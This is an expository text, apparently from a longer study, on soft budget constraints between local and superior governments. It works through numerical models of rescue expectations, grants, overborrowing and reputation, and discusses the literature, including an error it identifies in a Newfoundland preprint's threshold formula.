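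An expected rescue removes effort because it restores the manager's position, including the bonus, as well as the firm's. If a rescued manager lost the bonus, they would get 0 from shirking and 3 from hard work, however certain the rescue was.

Dewatripont and Maskin object that this line of work assumes a central authority cannot commit itself, without explaining why central authorities should have this weakness more than anyone else. A private bank with one huge borrower could find it just as hard to refuse help. They tried to answer this question with their own model of half-finished projects.

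### Effort by degrees

Real councils usually choose a level of effort between all and nothing, such as how many tax inspectors to employ or how hard to bargain with a contractor. Suppose a town needs 120 for its services and chooses how much revenue, *y*, to raise towards it. Raising *y* costs the town *y*²/200 in administration and unpopularity. Each further unit costs more than the last, because the first units come from people who pay on demand and the last from people whom the town has to take to court.

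The deficit is 120 − *y*. The superior government covers a share *m* of it, the marginal rescue rate. The town bears the rest, so it chooses *y* to minimise

*y*²/200 + (1 − *m*)(120 − *y*)

One more unit of revenue costs the town *y*/100 and saves it 1 − *m*. It goes on until the two are equal, which gives

*y* = 100(1 − *m*).

With no prospect of rescue, the town raises 100 and has a deficit of 20. If it expects the government to cover half of any deficit, it raises only 50, because raising each further unit would cost it more than the half unit it saves. Its deficit is then 70, and the rescue costs 35, not the 10 that a budget official might set aside based on the original deficit.

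| Marginal rescue rate | Revenue raised | Deficit | Rescue forecast from a deficit of 20 | Actual rescue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 90 | 30 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.25 | 75 | 45 | 5 | 11.25 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 70 | 10 | 35 |
| 0.75 | 25 | 95 | 15 | 71.25 |
| 1 | 0 | 120 | 20 | 120 |

The forecast is too low because it applies the rescue rate to the deficit of a town that expects no rescue. The error grows with the rate. At a rate of 0.1, the bill is 1.5 times the forecast, and at 0.5 it is 3.5 times the forecast.

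A superior government chooses a marginal rescue rate of 0.5 when κ = χ = 1, meaning that it finds paying and leaving a gap equally painful. Faced with a deficit of 70, it pays half, for a loss of ½ × 35² + ½ × 35² = 1,225. This is the best choice at that point, since paying nothing or paying everything would each give a loss of 2,450. But if the government had been able to commit to refusing, the town would have raised 100 and the loss would have been ½ × 20² = 200, about a sixth as large.

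The town leaves 50 units uncollected that would have cost it 37.5 to collect. Its own cost falls from 70 to 47.5, so it has a strong incentive to do this.

An expected rescue removes less effort when the cost of raising money climbs more steeply. If the cost were *y*³/30,000, a town that expected no rescue would still raise 100, but one that expected half its deficit to be covered would raise about 71 instead of 50, and the rescue would be about 25. Theory alone cannot determine which cost curve better fits a given town.

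### Two regions and one budget

In Kaiser (2008), *Restricted Bailouts and the Commitment Problem in Federations*, the town loses half its incentive for a different reason. Two identical regions each raise money by taxing residents and by saving on costs. Kaiser's examples of saving are closing schools that are losing pupils and buying software that lets an office manage with fewer staff. After the regions have acted, the national government divides a fixed sum between national services and grants, and it cares equally about everyone.

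When one region raises another unit of revenue, the national government cuts that region's grant and spends the money on the other region and on national services, so the region keeps only half the benefit. It therefore stops taxing when one more unit of local services would be worth twice as much to its residents as the private spending they would give up, and it stops saving at the corresponding point. Because both regions do this, local and national services are too small and the grants are too large.

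Kaiser also finds that regions with no hope of help tax too much and work too hard at saving. In this model, some grant is worth paying from the start because the national government has money that would do more good in the regions, and a region without the grant has to make up for it. A hard constraint can therefore produce more effort than is worthwhile. In the revenue example, though, there is little reason to object to a town raising 100, since its deficit also hurts the superior government.

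### Why a fixed grant does less harm

The town in the revenue example raises less because it loses half a unit of help for each unit it raises. A fixed grant doesn't shrink when the town collects more, so the town gains a full unit from every unit it raises. If the superior government gives the town 10 and sticks to that amount, the town still raises 100, as it would with no help, and the gap falls from 20 to 10. The superior government's loss is ½ × 10² + ½ × 10² = 100, half its loss from refusing to help.

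A larger fixed grant does weaken effort a little. If the town gets 35 whatever happens, it needs only 85 of its own to cover the 120 and, assuming it has no use for a surplus, it raises 85. It raises only 50 when the same 35 arrives as a half share of its deficit. The fixed grant also leaves the town better off, with a cost of about 36 instead of 47.5, and halves the superior government's loss to 612.5 because no gap remains.

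In practice, fixed grants may weaken tax collection even less than this. Besfamille (2019), in the lectures *Topics on Fiscal Federalism*, describes the flypaper effect, so called because the money sticks where it lands. Local governments spend a much larger share of a lump-sum grant than of an equal rise in their residents' incomes, so less of the grant than one might expect goes into lower taxes.

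The difficulty is keeping the grant fixed. Suppose the town has received its 10 and then raises only 50. Its deficit before any help is 70, and a government with κ = χ = 1 will want to pay 35 in all, so it adds another 25. A council that foresees this will raise 50, as it would have without the grant. Calling a grant fixed helps only if the superior government can refuse to top it up, but it was already unable to keep a promise to refuse help.

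Some grants rise with local spending for a good reason. If outsiders get a third of the benefit from a town's sewage works, a grant that pays a third of the cost encourages the town to build works of the right size. Akai and Sato (2005), in *Decentralized leadership meets soft budget*, argue that sharing costs makes a budget soft only when the superior government sets its share after the local governments have decided. It can match its share to the benefit to outsiders if it commits in advance, but if it waits, it ends up paying whatever it is unwilling to leave unpaid.

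Large grants and heavy debts often go together, and either can cause the other. *Local Government Finances* (2024) explains that transfers from a national pool make local services cheaper for local taxpayers, which discourages local revenue collection and lets debts build up. But a local government whose finances worsen for some other reason may also receive larger transfers, if the transfers are meant to fill budget gaps.

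### Low taxes and high spending

Expected rescues also change behaviour in ways that have little to do with slack management. A council may collect all its taxes promptly and at low cost but set the rate too low. Its residents keep the difference and can spend it on themselves, so the money isn't wasted in the way that an uncollected debt to the town may be, but they would have got more out of better services. Voters can also see a low rate and may reward it, whereas few people notice a tax office that answers its letters late.

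Akai and Sato show that the same higher-level government can push councils towards low taxes or high spending, depending on which the councils set first. If councils fix their tax rates and let services adjust to whatever grant arrives, they tax too little, because the revenue they raise goes into a common pool. If they fix their spending and let taxes adjust, they spend too much, because the grant spreads the cost over the whole country. A council that overspends this way may run each of its swimming pools well but have too many of them.

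In both cases the distortion is larger in smaller regions, even when regions of every size get help on the same terms. A region with a tenth of the country's people bears about a tenth of the cost of its own extra spending, while a region with half of them bears half.

The distortion can cancel out when a region's spending benefits everyone in the country equally, as work on a vaccine might. A region with a tenth of the population counts only a tenth of the benefit when it decides, so it would spend too little if it had to bear the full cost. If it expects to bear only a tenth of the cost, the two errors offset each other and it spends the right amount. Akai and Sato treat this as an extreme case, and most of what towns do, from street lighting to bin collection, mainly benefits local people.

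Akai and Sato argue that a council only has to expect that the national government will end up carrying the burden. It doesn't need to work out how a complicated grant formula will respond to its budget.

### Borrowing too much

A town that borrows 10 at 5% owes 10.5 next year. If it expects the national government to cover half of any extra deficit, it expects to repay only 5.25. It will then borrow to build a sports hall worth 7 to its residents, although repaying the loan costs the country 10.5. *Decentralization and overborrowing in a fiscal federation* (2018) models this incentive over many years. In the model, the national government pays larger transfers to local governments that start a year with more debt, which in effect lowers their cost of borrowing.

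The town can overborrow even if it is careful, collecting its taxes in full and buying the sports hall at a good price. The damage also lasts longer than that from lax tax collection, because a new council can start chasing unpaid taxes in its first week but has to go on repaying what the old one borrowed. Pettersson-Lidbom estimates that local governments in Sweden increase their debt by more than 20% on average when a hard budget constraint becomes soft.

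### Staying needy on purpose

The prospect of a rescue can make it worthwhile for an organisation to turn down an improvement that would cost it nothing, even though, unlike a shirking council, it saves no effort by doing so. Segal (1998), in *Monopoly and Soft Budget Constraint*, analyses a monopoly that invests too little so that it will make a loss and qualify for subsidies. The government pays because customers would lose a great deal if production stopped.

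Maskin (1996), in *Theories of the soft budget-constraint*, simplifies the argument by assuming that the investment is free, and shows how a firm "profits from deliberately putting itself in a position of weakness". Suppose the firm would earn a profit of 2 with the investment and lose 1 without it. Society values the firm's production enough that the government would pay a subsidy of up to 10 to keep it going even without the investment. If the firm can bargain for half of that, it receives 5 and ends up with 4 after its loss, which is more than the 2 it would earn by investing.

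The municipal counterpart is the locality in Wildasin's model that neglects its services to attract a rescue. A council that let its water pumps decay for this reason might still be monitoring them closely, so an inspector who checked only whether officials worked hard would miss the deliberate neglect.

Segal adds that a binding price ceiling can soften a monopoly's budget constraint, since a firm that cannot raise its prices is more likely to need help. A legal cap on local tax rates might have a similar effect. It protects residents from excessive taxes, but it also lets every council argue plausibly that it could not have balanced its budget alone.

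### Lobbying instead of managing

The town can also lobby to raise *p*. Suppose it puts the chance of a rescue at 30%. It makes an effort, and its expected cost is 1 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 1.35. Now suppose that for 0.5 it could raise the chance to 90% by hiring a well-connected adviser and entertaining enough members of parliament. It would then drop its effort, and its expected cost would fall to 0.5 + 2 × 0.1 = 0.7, so the council pays for the lobbying.

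Lobbying for a rescue is worse for the country than plain neglect. A town that stops trying saves the 1 that effort would have cost, which offsets part of the damage. Money spent on lobbying is lost, and it only shifts the bill from the town to other taxpayers. Akai and Sato expect politically favoured regions both to shirk and to work to stay in favour.

### Lenders who stop checking

Banks and bondholders can help keep a town careful if they stand to lose money. Suppose the town's lenders bear 4 of the 12 that outsiders lose in a crisis. If they expect no rescue, their expected loss is 1.6 a year when the town is careless and 0.4 when it is careful. Lenders who check the town's accounts and price in the risk they find will therefore charge a careful town about 1.2 less a year.

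This adds to the 1.5 that effort already saves the town. If the council and lenders put the same chance *p* on a rescue, the town tries as long as 2.7(1 − *p*) is at least 1, or until *p* reaches about 63%. Careful lenders therefore almost double how likely a rescue can be, despite the superior government's promise, before the town stops trying.

Lenders who are sure of a rescue expect to be repaid whatever the town does. They have no reason to pay an analyst to read its accounts, so they charge every town the same. The chance of rescue above which a council makes no effort then drops back to 33%. A council that puts the chance at 40% would make an effort if its lenders shared its doubts, because effort would save it 1.62. With confident lenders, effort saves it only 0.9, so it makes none.

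Dewatripont and Maskin's model also contains a lender who checks too little, but with the opposite result. A bank watches a project less closely because it has to share the proceeds with a second bank. The project is then worth less, finishing it is no longer profitable, and the borrower faces a harder constraint. A town's lenders, by contrast, check less because someone else will bear the loss, and their neglect makes the constraint softer. Their confidence in a rescue can be enough to end the council's effort, even if the council's own view of the government has not changed.

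## Whether repeated dealings can make refusal credible

The superior government in the running example rescues the town because refusing would cost it 12 and paying costs 10. That comparison covers only one year, but the government will face the same town next year, and a rescue now may lead the council to expect another. If the later damage outweighs the 2 that a rescue saves today, the government will want to refuse even without a law that holds it to its promise.

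### What one rescue costs in later years

Suppose the four steps of the example repeat every year without end. The council believes the promise as long as the superior government has never paid. After a single rescue, it expects one in every later crisis. Game theorists call this pattern a grim trigger.

While the council believes the government's promise not to rescue it, the council makes an effort and the government refuses to help, which costs the government 1.2 a year on average. After a rescue, the council stops believing the promise and makes no effort, and the government pays in every crisis, at 4.0 a year. One rescue therefore costs the government an extra 2.8 in every later year.

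When a crisis comes and trust is still intact, refusing costs the government 2 more today and saves it 2.8 a year from next year on. With a discount factor of δ, that stream of savings is worth 2.8 × δ/(1 − δ) today, so refusal is worthwhile if

2.8 × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 2

This holds when δ is at least the critical discount factor, 2/(2 + 2.8), or about 0.42. A government with a δ of 0.5 expects a total cost of 13.2 if it refuses and 14 if it pays, so it refuses. With a δ of 0.3, the totals are about 12.5 and 11.7, so it pays.

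Once a council stops trusting the government to refuse a rescue, the distrust can last for years without either side carrying out an unpleasant threat. The council saves money by making no effort because it expects a rescue, and the government pays in every crisis because it has no trust left to protect.

The same steps work for any numbers. Write *D* for what a failure costs outsiders, *R* for the cost of a rescue, and *p*₀ and *p*₁ for the risk of a crisis without and with effort. Refusing costs *D* − *R* more today and saves *p*₀*R* − *p*₁*D* in each later year, so the critical discount factor is

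(*D* − *R*) / [(*D* − *R*) + (*p*₀*R* − *p*₁*D*)]

| Outsiders' loss in a crisis (*D*) | Extra cost of refusing today | Saving in each later year | Critical discount factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 2.8 | 0.42 |
| 15 | 5 | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 10 | 2.0 | 0.83 |
| 30 | 20 | 1.0 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 30 | 0 | none is high enough |

A larger loss to outsiders makes refusal harder in two ways. The government loses more by refusing today, and it saves less later, because even a careful town has a crisis one year in ten and refusing then brings the larger loss. When *D* reaches 40, refusing to rescue a careful town costs 4.0 a year on average, as much as always rescuing a careless one, so even a government that could bind itself to refuse would gain nothing by doing so.

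The limit of 40 exists because a council can suffer a crisis even when it makes an effort. It equals *R* × *p*₀/*p*₁, so it would rise to 80 if effort cut the risk to 5%, and there would be no limit if effort prevented crises altogether. Repetition works best where a careful council can be nearly sure of avoiding a crisis.

A government that discounts next year by about 5% has a δ of roughly 0.95. With the other numbers unchanged, it could refuse any town whose failure costs outsiders less than about 29.7, nearly three times the cost of the rescue. On these figures, patience alone should keep most budgets hard, so something the calculation leaves out would have to explain frequent rescues.

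### When towns forget

The calculation assumes that councils never forget a rescue, but council members retire and treasurers change jobs. If the town distrusts the government for only one year after a rescue, the government loses 2.8 the following year and nothing after that. It then refuses only if 2.8δ is at least 2, so the critical discount factor rises to 0.71. The critical factor is 0.48 with two years of distrust and 0.44 with three, so in this case a memory of two or three years supports refusal nearly as well as a permanent one.

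How long the town remembers matters more when the harm to outsiders is greater. If outsiders lose 20, a year of distrust costs the government only 2, while paying now saves it 10. Even with a δ of 0.95, the town would have to stay distrustful for six years for refusal to be worthwhile.

The superior government would gain from shortening that period, since renewed trust would save it 2.8 a year. After a rescue, it would like to announce that this was the last one and start again. In many repeated games, both sides would gain by forgetting a breach, so neither takes the penalty seriously. Here, the town would lose 1.5 a year by trusting again, so it does not want to be convinced. But the council cannot choose what to believe, and a new minister with a stern record may convince it anyway.

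If a government can restore councils' trust in its refusals with a speech, a rescue does the government no later harm, and it will pay in every crisis. A government that wants the loss of trust to keep it firm therefore needs councils whose trust is hard to regain.

### Ministers who will not be there

The savings from refusal arrive over many years, but ministers often leave office before then. Take a minister who discounts next year at 0.95 but expects only a 40% chance each year of still being in office the next. If the minister ignores whatever happens after leaving office, the effective discount factor is 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.38. That is below the 0.42 needed for refusal, so the minister pays for the rescue, although the same person with a secure job would refuse. In this example, refusal requires at least a 44% chance of staying in office each year, or 88% if a failure costs outsiders 20.

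A fixed end date undermines the credibility of refusal more than an uncertain one. Suppose everyone knows that the arrangement ends after ten years, perhaps because parliament has voted to abolish the tier of government above the town. In year ten the government has no future dealings to protect, so it will pay, and the council will make no effort. In year nine the government loses nothing by paying, since the council will make no effort in year ten anyway. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the council never makes an effort. If the arrangement instead has a 10% chance of ending each year, a government with a δ of 0.95 has an effective factor of about 0.86 and can refuse even the town whose failure costs outsiders 20.

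An election can act as a known last year too. If councils always ignore the old government's record when judging a new one, the outgoing government has no reputation to protect by refusing a rescue in its final year. Councils expect this, so refusing the year before would not deter them either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year of the term. Refusal stays credible across elections only if ministers care what their successors inherit, or if councils judge governments of different parties by a common record.

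People do not usually reason back from a distant end date so strictly. *Finitely Repeated Voluntary Provision of a Public Good* (Klumpp, 2010) studies a game with a known last round in which people pay towards something they all share. If they care slightly about something besides money, or settle for a result that is good enough, contributions can be large for most of the game and then fall sharply towards the end. A government might likewise refuse bailouts for years, then give in as a known end approaches. Councils' doubts about what kind of government they face can have a similar effect, which the next section discusses.

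### Good expectations and bad ones

Patience makes trust possible but doesn't guarantee it. A government with a δ of 0.9 can keep a trusting council careful forever. But if the council has never trusted it, the government pays in every crisis and the council makes no effort. Both patterns are equilibria, meaning that neither side can do better by changing its behavior alone. The government's expected cost from next year on, in today's money, is 10.8 with trust and 36 without it. These calculations don't show which equilibrium a country will end up in.

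If both sides are patient enough, repeated dealings can sustain a very wide range of patterns of rescue and refusal, a general result about repeated games known as the folk theorem. For example, a council might still expect refusal after one rescue but not after two, or after a rescue from flooding but not after a rescue from overspending. A forecaster who knows all the costs and the discount factor therefore still can't tell from them alone whether a government will refuse.

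The economists V. V. Chari and Patrick Kehoe describe two problems that a government without commitment may have. In some models a good equilibrium exists alongside bad ones, which they call a fragility problem. In the model of their 2013 paper, *Bailouts, Time Inconsistency, and Optimal Regulation*, even the best equilibrium contains bailouts if the government is impatient enough, which they call an incentive problem. The town example has a fragility problem when δ is above 0.42 and an incentive problem when δ is below it, because then no set of expectations can keep the budget hard.

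An impatient government needs a change in its costs, whereas a patient one that councils distrust may need only enough commitment to rule out the bad equilibrium. In *Time-Consistent Implementation in Macroeconomic Games*, Barthélemy and Mengus study how much commitment governments in general need to do this, and describe governments' power to commit as neither infinite nor zero. In the town example, if a law has a two-thirds chance of holding in any crisis, even the most sceptical council puts the chance of a rescue at 1/3, which is low enough for it to make an effort.

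### Two regions borrowing against one income

Repeated dealings can also create a soft budget constraint that would not exist if the dealings lasted a fixed number of years. Takahashi, Takemoto and Suzuki (2012), in *Soft Budget Constraints Problem without Interregional Transfers*, study two regions that each earn 1 unit a year and a central government that can move money between them. Each year the center sets the transfers, and then both regions choose their taxes and borrowing. If one region can't repay its debt, the other has to cover it.

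When the number of years is fixed, the center evens out the regions' debts in the final year, so a region that has borrowed more than its neighbour gets half the difference back, with interest. Both regions foresee this and borrow too much. If the center can commit at the start to pay nothing, they borrow sensibly.

With no final year, that commitment is no longer enough. Lenders will lend to either region as long as the regions' combined debt stays below the value of their combined future income. Each region can therefore borrow against the other's future income, and each has reason to do it first. Takahashi and colleagues compare this to a social dilemma, and the mathematics matches an existing model of two countries fishing the same stock.

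The paper's formulas show the size of the problem in an example with a yearly discount factor of 0.95 and an interest rate of about 5.3%, which make steady spending the best plan. The regions start without debt and together earn 2 a year, so their present and future income is worth 40. Under the best plan, they spend 5% of this each year, which is the 2 they earn. In the equilibrium, they spend about 9.5%, or 3.8 in the first year, and borrow the 1.8 that their income doesn't cover. Their wealth, net of debt, halves in about 14 years. After 30 years they spend less than 0.9 a year because most of their income goes to lenders.

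No transfer policy changes this. The regions treat any transfer as extra income for their residents, and since every gain for one region is a loss for the other, their joint borrowing limit stays the same.

If the center fixes the whole path of transfers in advance, there is an efficient equilibrium in which each region lives within its own means. But the wasteful equilibrium, in which regions overborrow, also remains. A region that expects its neighbour to overborrow has no reason to save, because its savings would go to pay the neighbour's debts. The regions may not agree on which equilibrium is better, since a region that starts with much more debt than the other can gain from the wasteful one.

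The result assumes that somebody always repays the lenders, and the center's commitment does not change this. A promise not to pay subsidies achieves little if creditors can still collect from neighbouring regions. Takahashi and colleagues distinguish a promise about transfers from one about debt guarantees and leave the second for later work. If lenders expected to lose money on a region that borrowed beyond its own income, they would probably stop lending to it much earlier, and the race would end.

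In the endless version without fixed transfers, Takahashi and colleagues consider only behaviour that depends on the current debts and transfers, so no one can react to past misconduct. They leave out triggers, which would allow such reactions, because the folk theorem then allows almost any outcome and because governments in practice do not seem to penalise each other for raising taxes or borrowing more. The second reason applies less to the town example, because the town can stop believing the superior government without meaning to penalise it, and councils need no agreement or courage to do that. The Hungarian hospitals that needed a second rescue are at least consistent with such a loss of belief.

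### Several towns at once

Most superior governments deal with many towns, which can make refusal much easier. Suppose ten identical towns hear of every rescue, and after one rescue they all stop trusting the government to refuse. If one town fails, rescuing it still saves 2, but the government then loses 2.8 a year on each of the ten. The critical discount factor falls to 2/30, or about 0.07, so even a very short-sighted government would refuse.

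This advantage disappears if the state rolls over a loan and only the rescued town finds out, because the later cost is then 2.8 a year again and the critical factor is again 0.42. A government with a δ of 0.3 would therefore secretly help a town that it had refused in public. Publishing every loan extension and tax deferral would lead such a government to refuse these too, provided that nobody could hide them.

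Several failures in the same year have the opposite effect. At a δ of 0.3, losing the trust of all ten towns costs the government 12 in present value. Rescuing six towns saves 12, and rescuing seven saves 14. So the government can refuse rescues when up to six towns fail, but it pays when more do.

The government need not rescue everyone, however. In Chari and Kehoe's model, managers slacken when they expect a bailout. If the government deals with firms only once, it bails out every distressed one. If the dealings repeat, an unexpectedly large bailout leads everyone to expect full rescue from then on, and a government that is not patient enough to refuse entirely bails out only some firms. Suppose nine of the ten towns fail and all ten expect the government to save three. It loses no trust by saving three. Saving the other six would gain it 12 and lose it 12, so it has no reason to save them.

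When many towns fail at once, each failure can also do more harm. If lenders panic and outsiders lose 30 instead of 12 for each of ten failed towns, rescuing all of them saves 200 today. As long as such years are rare, the later cost is still 28 a year, and the critical discount factor is about 0.88. A minister who isn't fairly sure of keeping the job will therefore rescue the towns.

Councils can work this out in advance. A careful town makes an effort only if it thinks the chance of a rescue is 1/3 or less, so it will stop trying if more than a third of its crises would come in years when most other towns are also in trouble. It may also prefer to fail when other towns do. Chari and Kehoe mention earlier research in which the existence of a bailout authority leads banks to take on the same risks. Towns could do likewise by borrowing from the same lender or relying on the same property boom,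 even if none of them planned it.

### A formula for Newfoundland

Few papers on soft budgets explicitly state a critical discount factor, so the one in Guo (2025), *Optimal Transfer Mechanism for Municipal Soft-Budget Constraints in Newfoundland*, is worth checking. It applies to the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador, which has more than 260 local units, many of them small and thinly populated. The province must approve their long-term borrowing and often guarantees it. Guo writes that the province almost always prefers a rescue to a municipal bankruptcy.

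Most of the preprint, in its second version of August 2025, concerns a single year in which the province can commit itself in advance to a grant and a cap on rescues. An appendix then asks whether a province that meets its municipalities every year could keep to a policy of no rescues. Guo uses a grim trigger: after one rescue, municipalities expect help forever. The province's discount factor is ρ. The temptation to rescue is at most ω_T − ω_b, the difference between the value that a municipality puts on a dollar of ordinary grant and on a dollar of rescue money. The cost of lost trust is at least κ + γ a year, where κ measures how fast the cost of rescues rises with their size and γ is the cost to the province of a dollar of grant. Refusal is then worthwhile if

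ρ/(1 − ρ) × (κ + γ) ≥ ω_T − ω_b

Solving this for ρ gives a threshold of (ω_T − ω_b)/(κ + γ + ω_T − ω_b), which has the same form as the formula for the town. The preprint's introduction and appendix instead have κ + γ in the numerator, which gives 1 minus the correct threshold.

The slip makes the threshold rise with the yearly cost of lost trust, κ + γ, when it should fall. If that cost is 3 and the temptation is 1, the correct threshold is 0.25 and the printed one is 0.75. If the cost rises to 9, the correct threshold falls to 0.10, since the province has more to lose, while the printed one rises to 0.90. In both cases, a province with a ρ of 0.5 would wrongly conclude that it couldn't hold out. If the cost is 1 and the temptation is 3, the correct threshold is 0.75 and the printed one is 0.25, so the same province would trust a promise that it was going to break.

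Even with the numerator corrected, the threshold may overstate the patience a province needs to hold out, because the appendix uses the largest possible temptation and the smallest possible later cost. If officials in the town example knew only that a rescue saves at most 3 and later costs at least 2 a year, they would calculate a threshold of 0.6, although 0.42 is enough.

The choice of quantities is a more serious weakness. The formula measures the province's temptation with the two ω terms, which describe what a municipality wants. Guo (2025) notes in a more general companion preprint, *Two-Instrument Screening under Soft Budget Constraints*, that these weights do not enter the province's costs directly. The formula also omits the harm that a bankrupt municipality does to others, which is the main reason the province gives for wanting to pay. In the town example, raising that harm from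 12 to 40 makes refusal impossible where it had been easy, but it would not change the result of Guo's formula. The appendix also states the yearly cost of lost trust without working out how much less effort municipalities would make.

A later version of the Newfoundland preprint keeps the claim about a discount-factor threshold in its abstract but omits the derivation, and the companion preprint does not list a threshold among its results. Guo's idea that patience can support refusal is sound and follows from the standard argument about repeated games, but the specific threshold should not guide a province's decisions.

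### Rulers who gain from soft budgets

In every case so far, a longer horizon has made refusal easier. Robinson and Torvik (2009) reach the opposite conclusion in *A political economy theory of the soft budget constraint*, which models two politicians competing for power over endless periods. As in the model of half-finished projects, a project needs 1 unit of money now and 1 more next period, but here each politician finds it cheaper to pay money to a core group of supporters than to anyone else.

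Suppose a project run by a politician's supporters returns 1.2, and finishing it costs the politician 1. The politician would finish it. A rival who loses 0.3 on every unit paid to the other side's supporters would face a cost of 1.3 and abandon it. People who depend on the project therefore have a strong reason to keep the incumbent in power. The incumbent starts a project that loses money overall because a good one would survive a change of government and so win no loyalty.

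In this model, politicians with a more secure hold on power are more likely to fund such projects. Their supporters can count on the second payment, so the promise is worth more to them, and keeping office is worth more to the politician. Robinson and Torvik find the same tendency in less democratic countries, where a ruler needs the support of fewer than half the people. They give Kenya as one example. Within six years of Daniel arap Moi succeeding Jomo Kenyatta as president, the share of road spending that went to Moi's political base rose from 32% to 67%, while the share for Kenyatta's fell from 44% to 16%. This is evidence that rulers favour their own regions, but not that an expected rescue caused the spending.

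Politicians and voters in the model respond only to the current state of affairs, so it leaves out lost trust and can't show that lost trust would fail to restrain a ruler. But the critical discount factor can be adjusted for the ruler's motive. If every rescue brings a minister political support worth 4, its net cost falls from 10 to 6, and the critical factor rises from 0.42 to 0.83. If the support is worth 7, the net cost is 3. Always rescuing a careless town then costs the minister 1.2 a year, the same as refusing a careful one, and no amount of patience will make refusal credible. A long-serving minister can therefore be the most likely to keep a hard budget or the least likely to want one, depending on how much support a rescue brings.

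### Adding to what patience can do

If repetition alone does not make refusal credible, the government can try to change the costs it will face in a crisis. Chari and Kehoe recommend limiting debt relative to a firm's value. With less money at stake in a bankruptcy, the government gains less from a bailout today, and because the limits also improve later incentives, it loses more by bailing the firm out. In the town formula, if a borrowing limit cuts outsiders' loss from 20 to 12, refusal costs 8 less today, the later saving rises from 2 to 2.8 a year, and the critical discount factor drops from 0.83 to 0.42. In the published version, Chari and Kehoe (2016) add a tax on size to the borrowing limits.

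Akai and Sato (2009), in *Soft Budgets and Local Borrowing Regulation in a Dynamic Decentralized Leadership Model*, find that central control of local borrowing is "of no use" when a well-meaning central government cannot commit and local governments both borrow and invest in future productivity. A simple example shows how a borrowing limit can fail in this setting. A region wants to spend 4 more this year and expects the center to cover half of next year's shortfall. It can borrow the 4 or, if the center forbids that, cancel an investment that would have brought in 4 next year. Next year's shortfall is the same either way, and the center covers half of it.

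The two results differ because they concern different kinds of limit. A cap works if it reduces the harm that the superior government will later want to repair, and it fails if the local government can create the same shortfall another way. A superior government that limits borrowing would also have to watch for neglected roads and unfunded pensions, which can leave the same shortfall as a loan.

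The form of the help may matter as well. Akai and Sato (2019), in *The role of matching grants as a commitment device*, take an earlier model in which a soft budget can be the better choice from the outset and extend it to a repeated setting. They let the central government use a matching grant after the local government has acted. The grant serves as a commitment device and may leave the country better off than a choice between a purely hard and a purely soft budget. Because the local government still pays a share of the cost when it gets help, it has a reason to be careful besides the fear of refusal. This works only if the central government keeps to the matching rate when a town claims that it can't raise its share.

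## Whether a reputation for refusing can be built

In the repeated version of the town example, everyone knew the superior government's costs and which year would be the last, and that was enough to make every earlier threat to refuse a rescue unbelievable. Towns seldom know that much. A council may think the new finance minister would refuse a rescue even if refusing did serious damage, out of principle or because a rescue would end the minister's career. It can't be sure, so it watches what the minister does.

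Game theorists model such doubts by supposing that the government is one of two types. A committed government never rescues anyone, while an opportunist does so whenever that leaves it better off, counting later years as well as the present. The government knows its type, but the town does not. The government's reputation, written μ (mu), is the probability the town assigns to its being committed. The method dates from 1982, when David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, used it to explain why a large firm might fight new competitors at a loss.

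### Two years with an unknown type

Suppose the town deals with the same government for two years. In a second-year crisis, an opportunistic government pays 10 for a rescue rather than lose 12 by refusing, so only a committed government refuses. The town makes an effort if it thinks the chance of a rescue is 1/3 or less. In the second year, the government therefore needs a reputation of at least 2/3, meaning the town must think there is at least a 2/3 chance that the government is committed.

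In a first-year crisis, an opportunist can pay and reveal that it is an opportunist, or it can refuse and lose 2 more than if it had paid. Refusing helps it only if that persuades the town to try next year, which would cut the opportunist's expected rescue bill from 4 to 1. Saving 3 next year makes up for losing 2 now if 3δ is at least 2, so the discount factor δ has to be at least 2/3.

Suppose the town initially believes there is a 1/2 chance that the government is committed to refusing bailouts. If opportunists, meaning governments that are not committed, always refused in the first year, the town would learn nothing from a refusal. Its belief would stay at 1/2, it would make no effort, and the opportunist would have lost 2 with no later gain. If opportunists always paid, a refusal would prove that the government was committed, the town would certainly try, and an opportunist would do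 better to refuse. Since an opportunist would depart from either pattern, it refuses only some of the time.

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how often. If the opportunist refuses with probability *r*, the government's reputation after a refusal is

μ / (μ + (1 − μ)*r*)

After a refusal, the probability that the government is committed must be 2/3, the point where the town is undecided about making an effort. This requires an opportunist to refuse with probability *r* = μ/(2(1 − μ)), which is 1/2 when μ is 1/2. In that case, if 100 governments face a first-year crisis, 50 of each type, all 50 committed ones and 25 of the opportunists refuse, so 50 of the 75 that refuse, or 2/3, are committed. The town then makes an effort just often enough to keep the opportunist undecided too, which is about 74% of the time if δ is 0.9.

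When μ = 1/2, the town expects before the crisis that a rescue has only a 25% chance, so it makes an effort in the first year, although it would not in the last. In general, it expects a refusal with probability 1.5μ. It makes an effort in the first year only if this probability is at least 2/3, so μ must be at least 4/9.

| Reputation at the start | How often an opportunist refuses in a first-year crisis | Chance of rescue in the town's eyes | Effort in the first year | Reputation after a refusal |
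|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 12.5% | 70% | no | 2/3 |
| 4/9 | 40% | 33% | just worthwhile | 2/3 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 25% | yes | 2/3 |
| 0.6 | 75% | 10% | yes | 2/3 |
| 0.8 | always | 0% | yes | 0.8 |

The more years remain, the smaller the reputation needed to keep the town careful. With three years to go, a reputation of 8/27, or about 30%, is enough, and with ten years to go, less than 2% is enough.

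However, a government can build a reputation for refusing bailouts only in a crisis. A town that makes an effort in the first year has a 90% chance of avoiding a crisis, and if it does, it learns nothing about the government. It enters the second year believing that the chance of a refusal is 1/2. Effort is worthwhile only if that chance is at least 2/3, so the town stops trying. Even after ten years without a crisis, a minister has no record of refusal.

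An opportunist also won't build a reputation if refusing costs too much. If outsiders would lose 15 instead of 12, a refusal costs the opportunist 5 now and saves it at most 3 next year, so it always bails the town out. The town then needs the government to have a reputation of 2/3 in the first year as well. But a government that does refuse proves at once that it is committed, because no opportunist would have done it. No reputation can be built if towns are certain that no government is committed. With μ at zero, Bayes' rule leaves it at zero after any number of refusals, and towns explain each one as a mistake.

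### Testing the government's resolve

Real fiscal crises usually build up over years, which gives the central and regional governments time to test each other. *Achieving Fiscal Discipline in Federations* (Rodden 2004) models a regional government hit by a lasting shock such as a recession.

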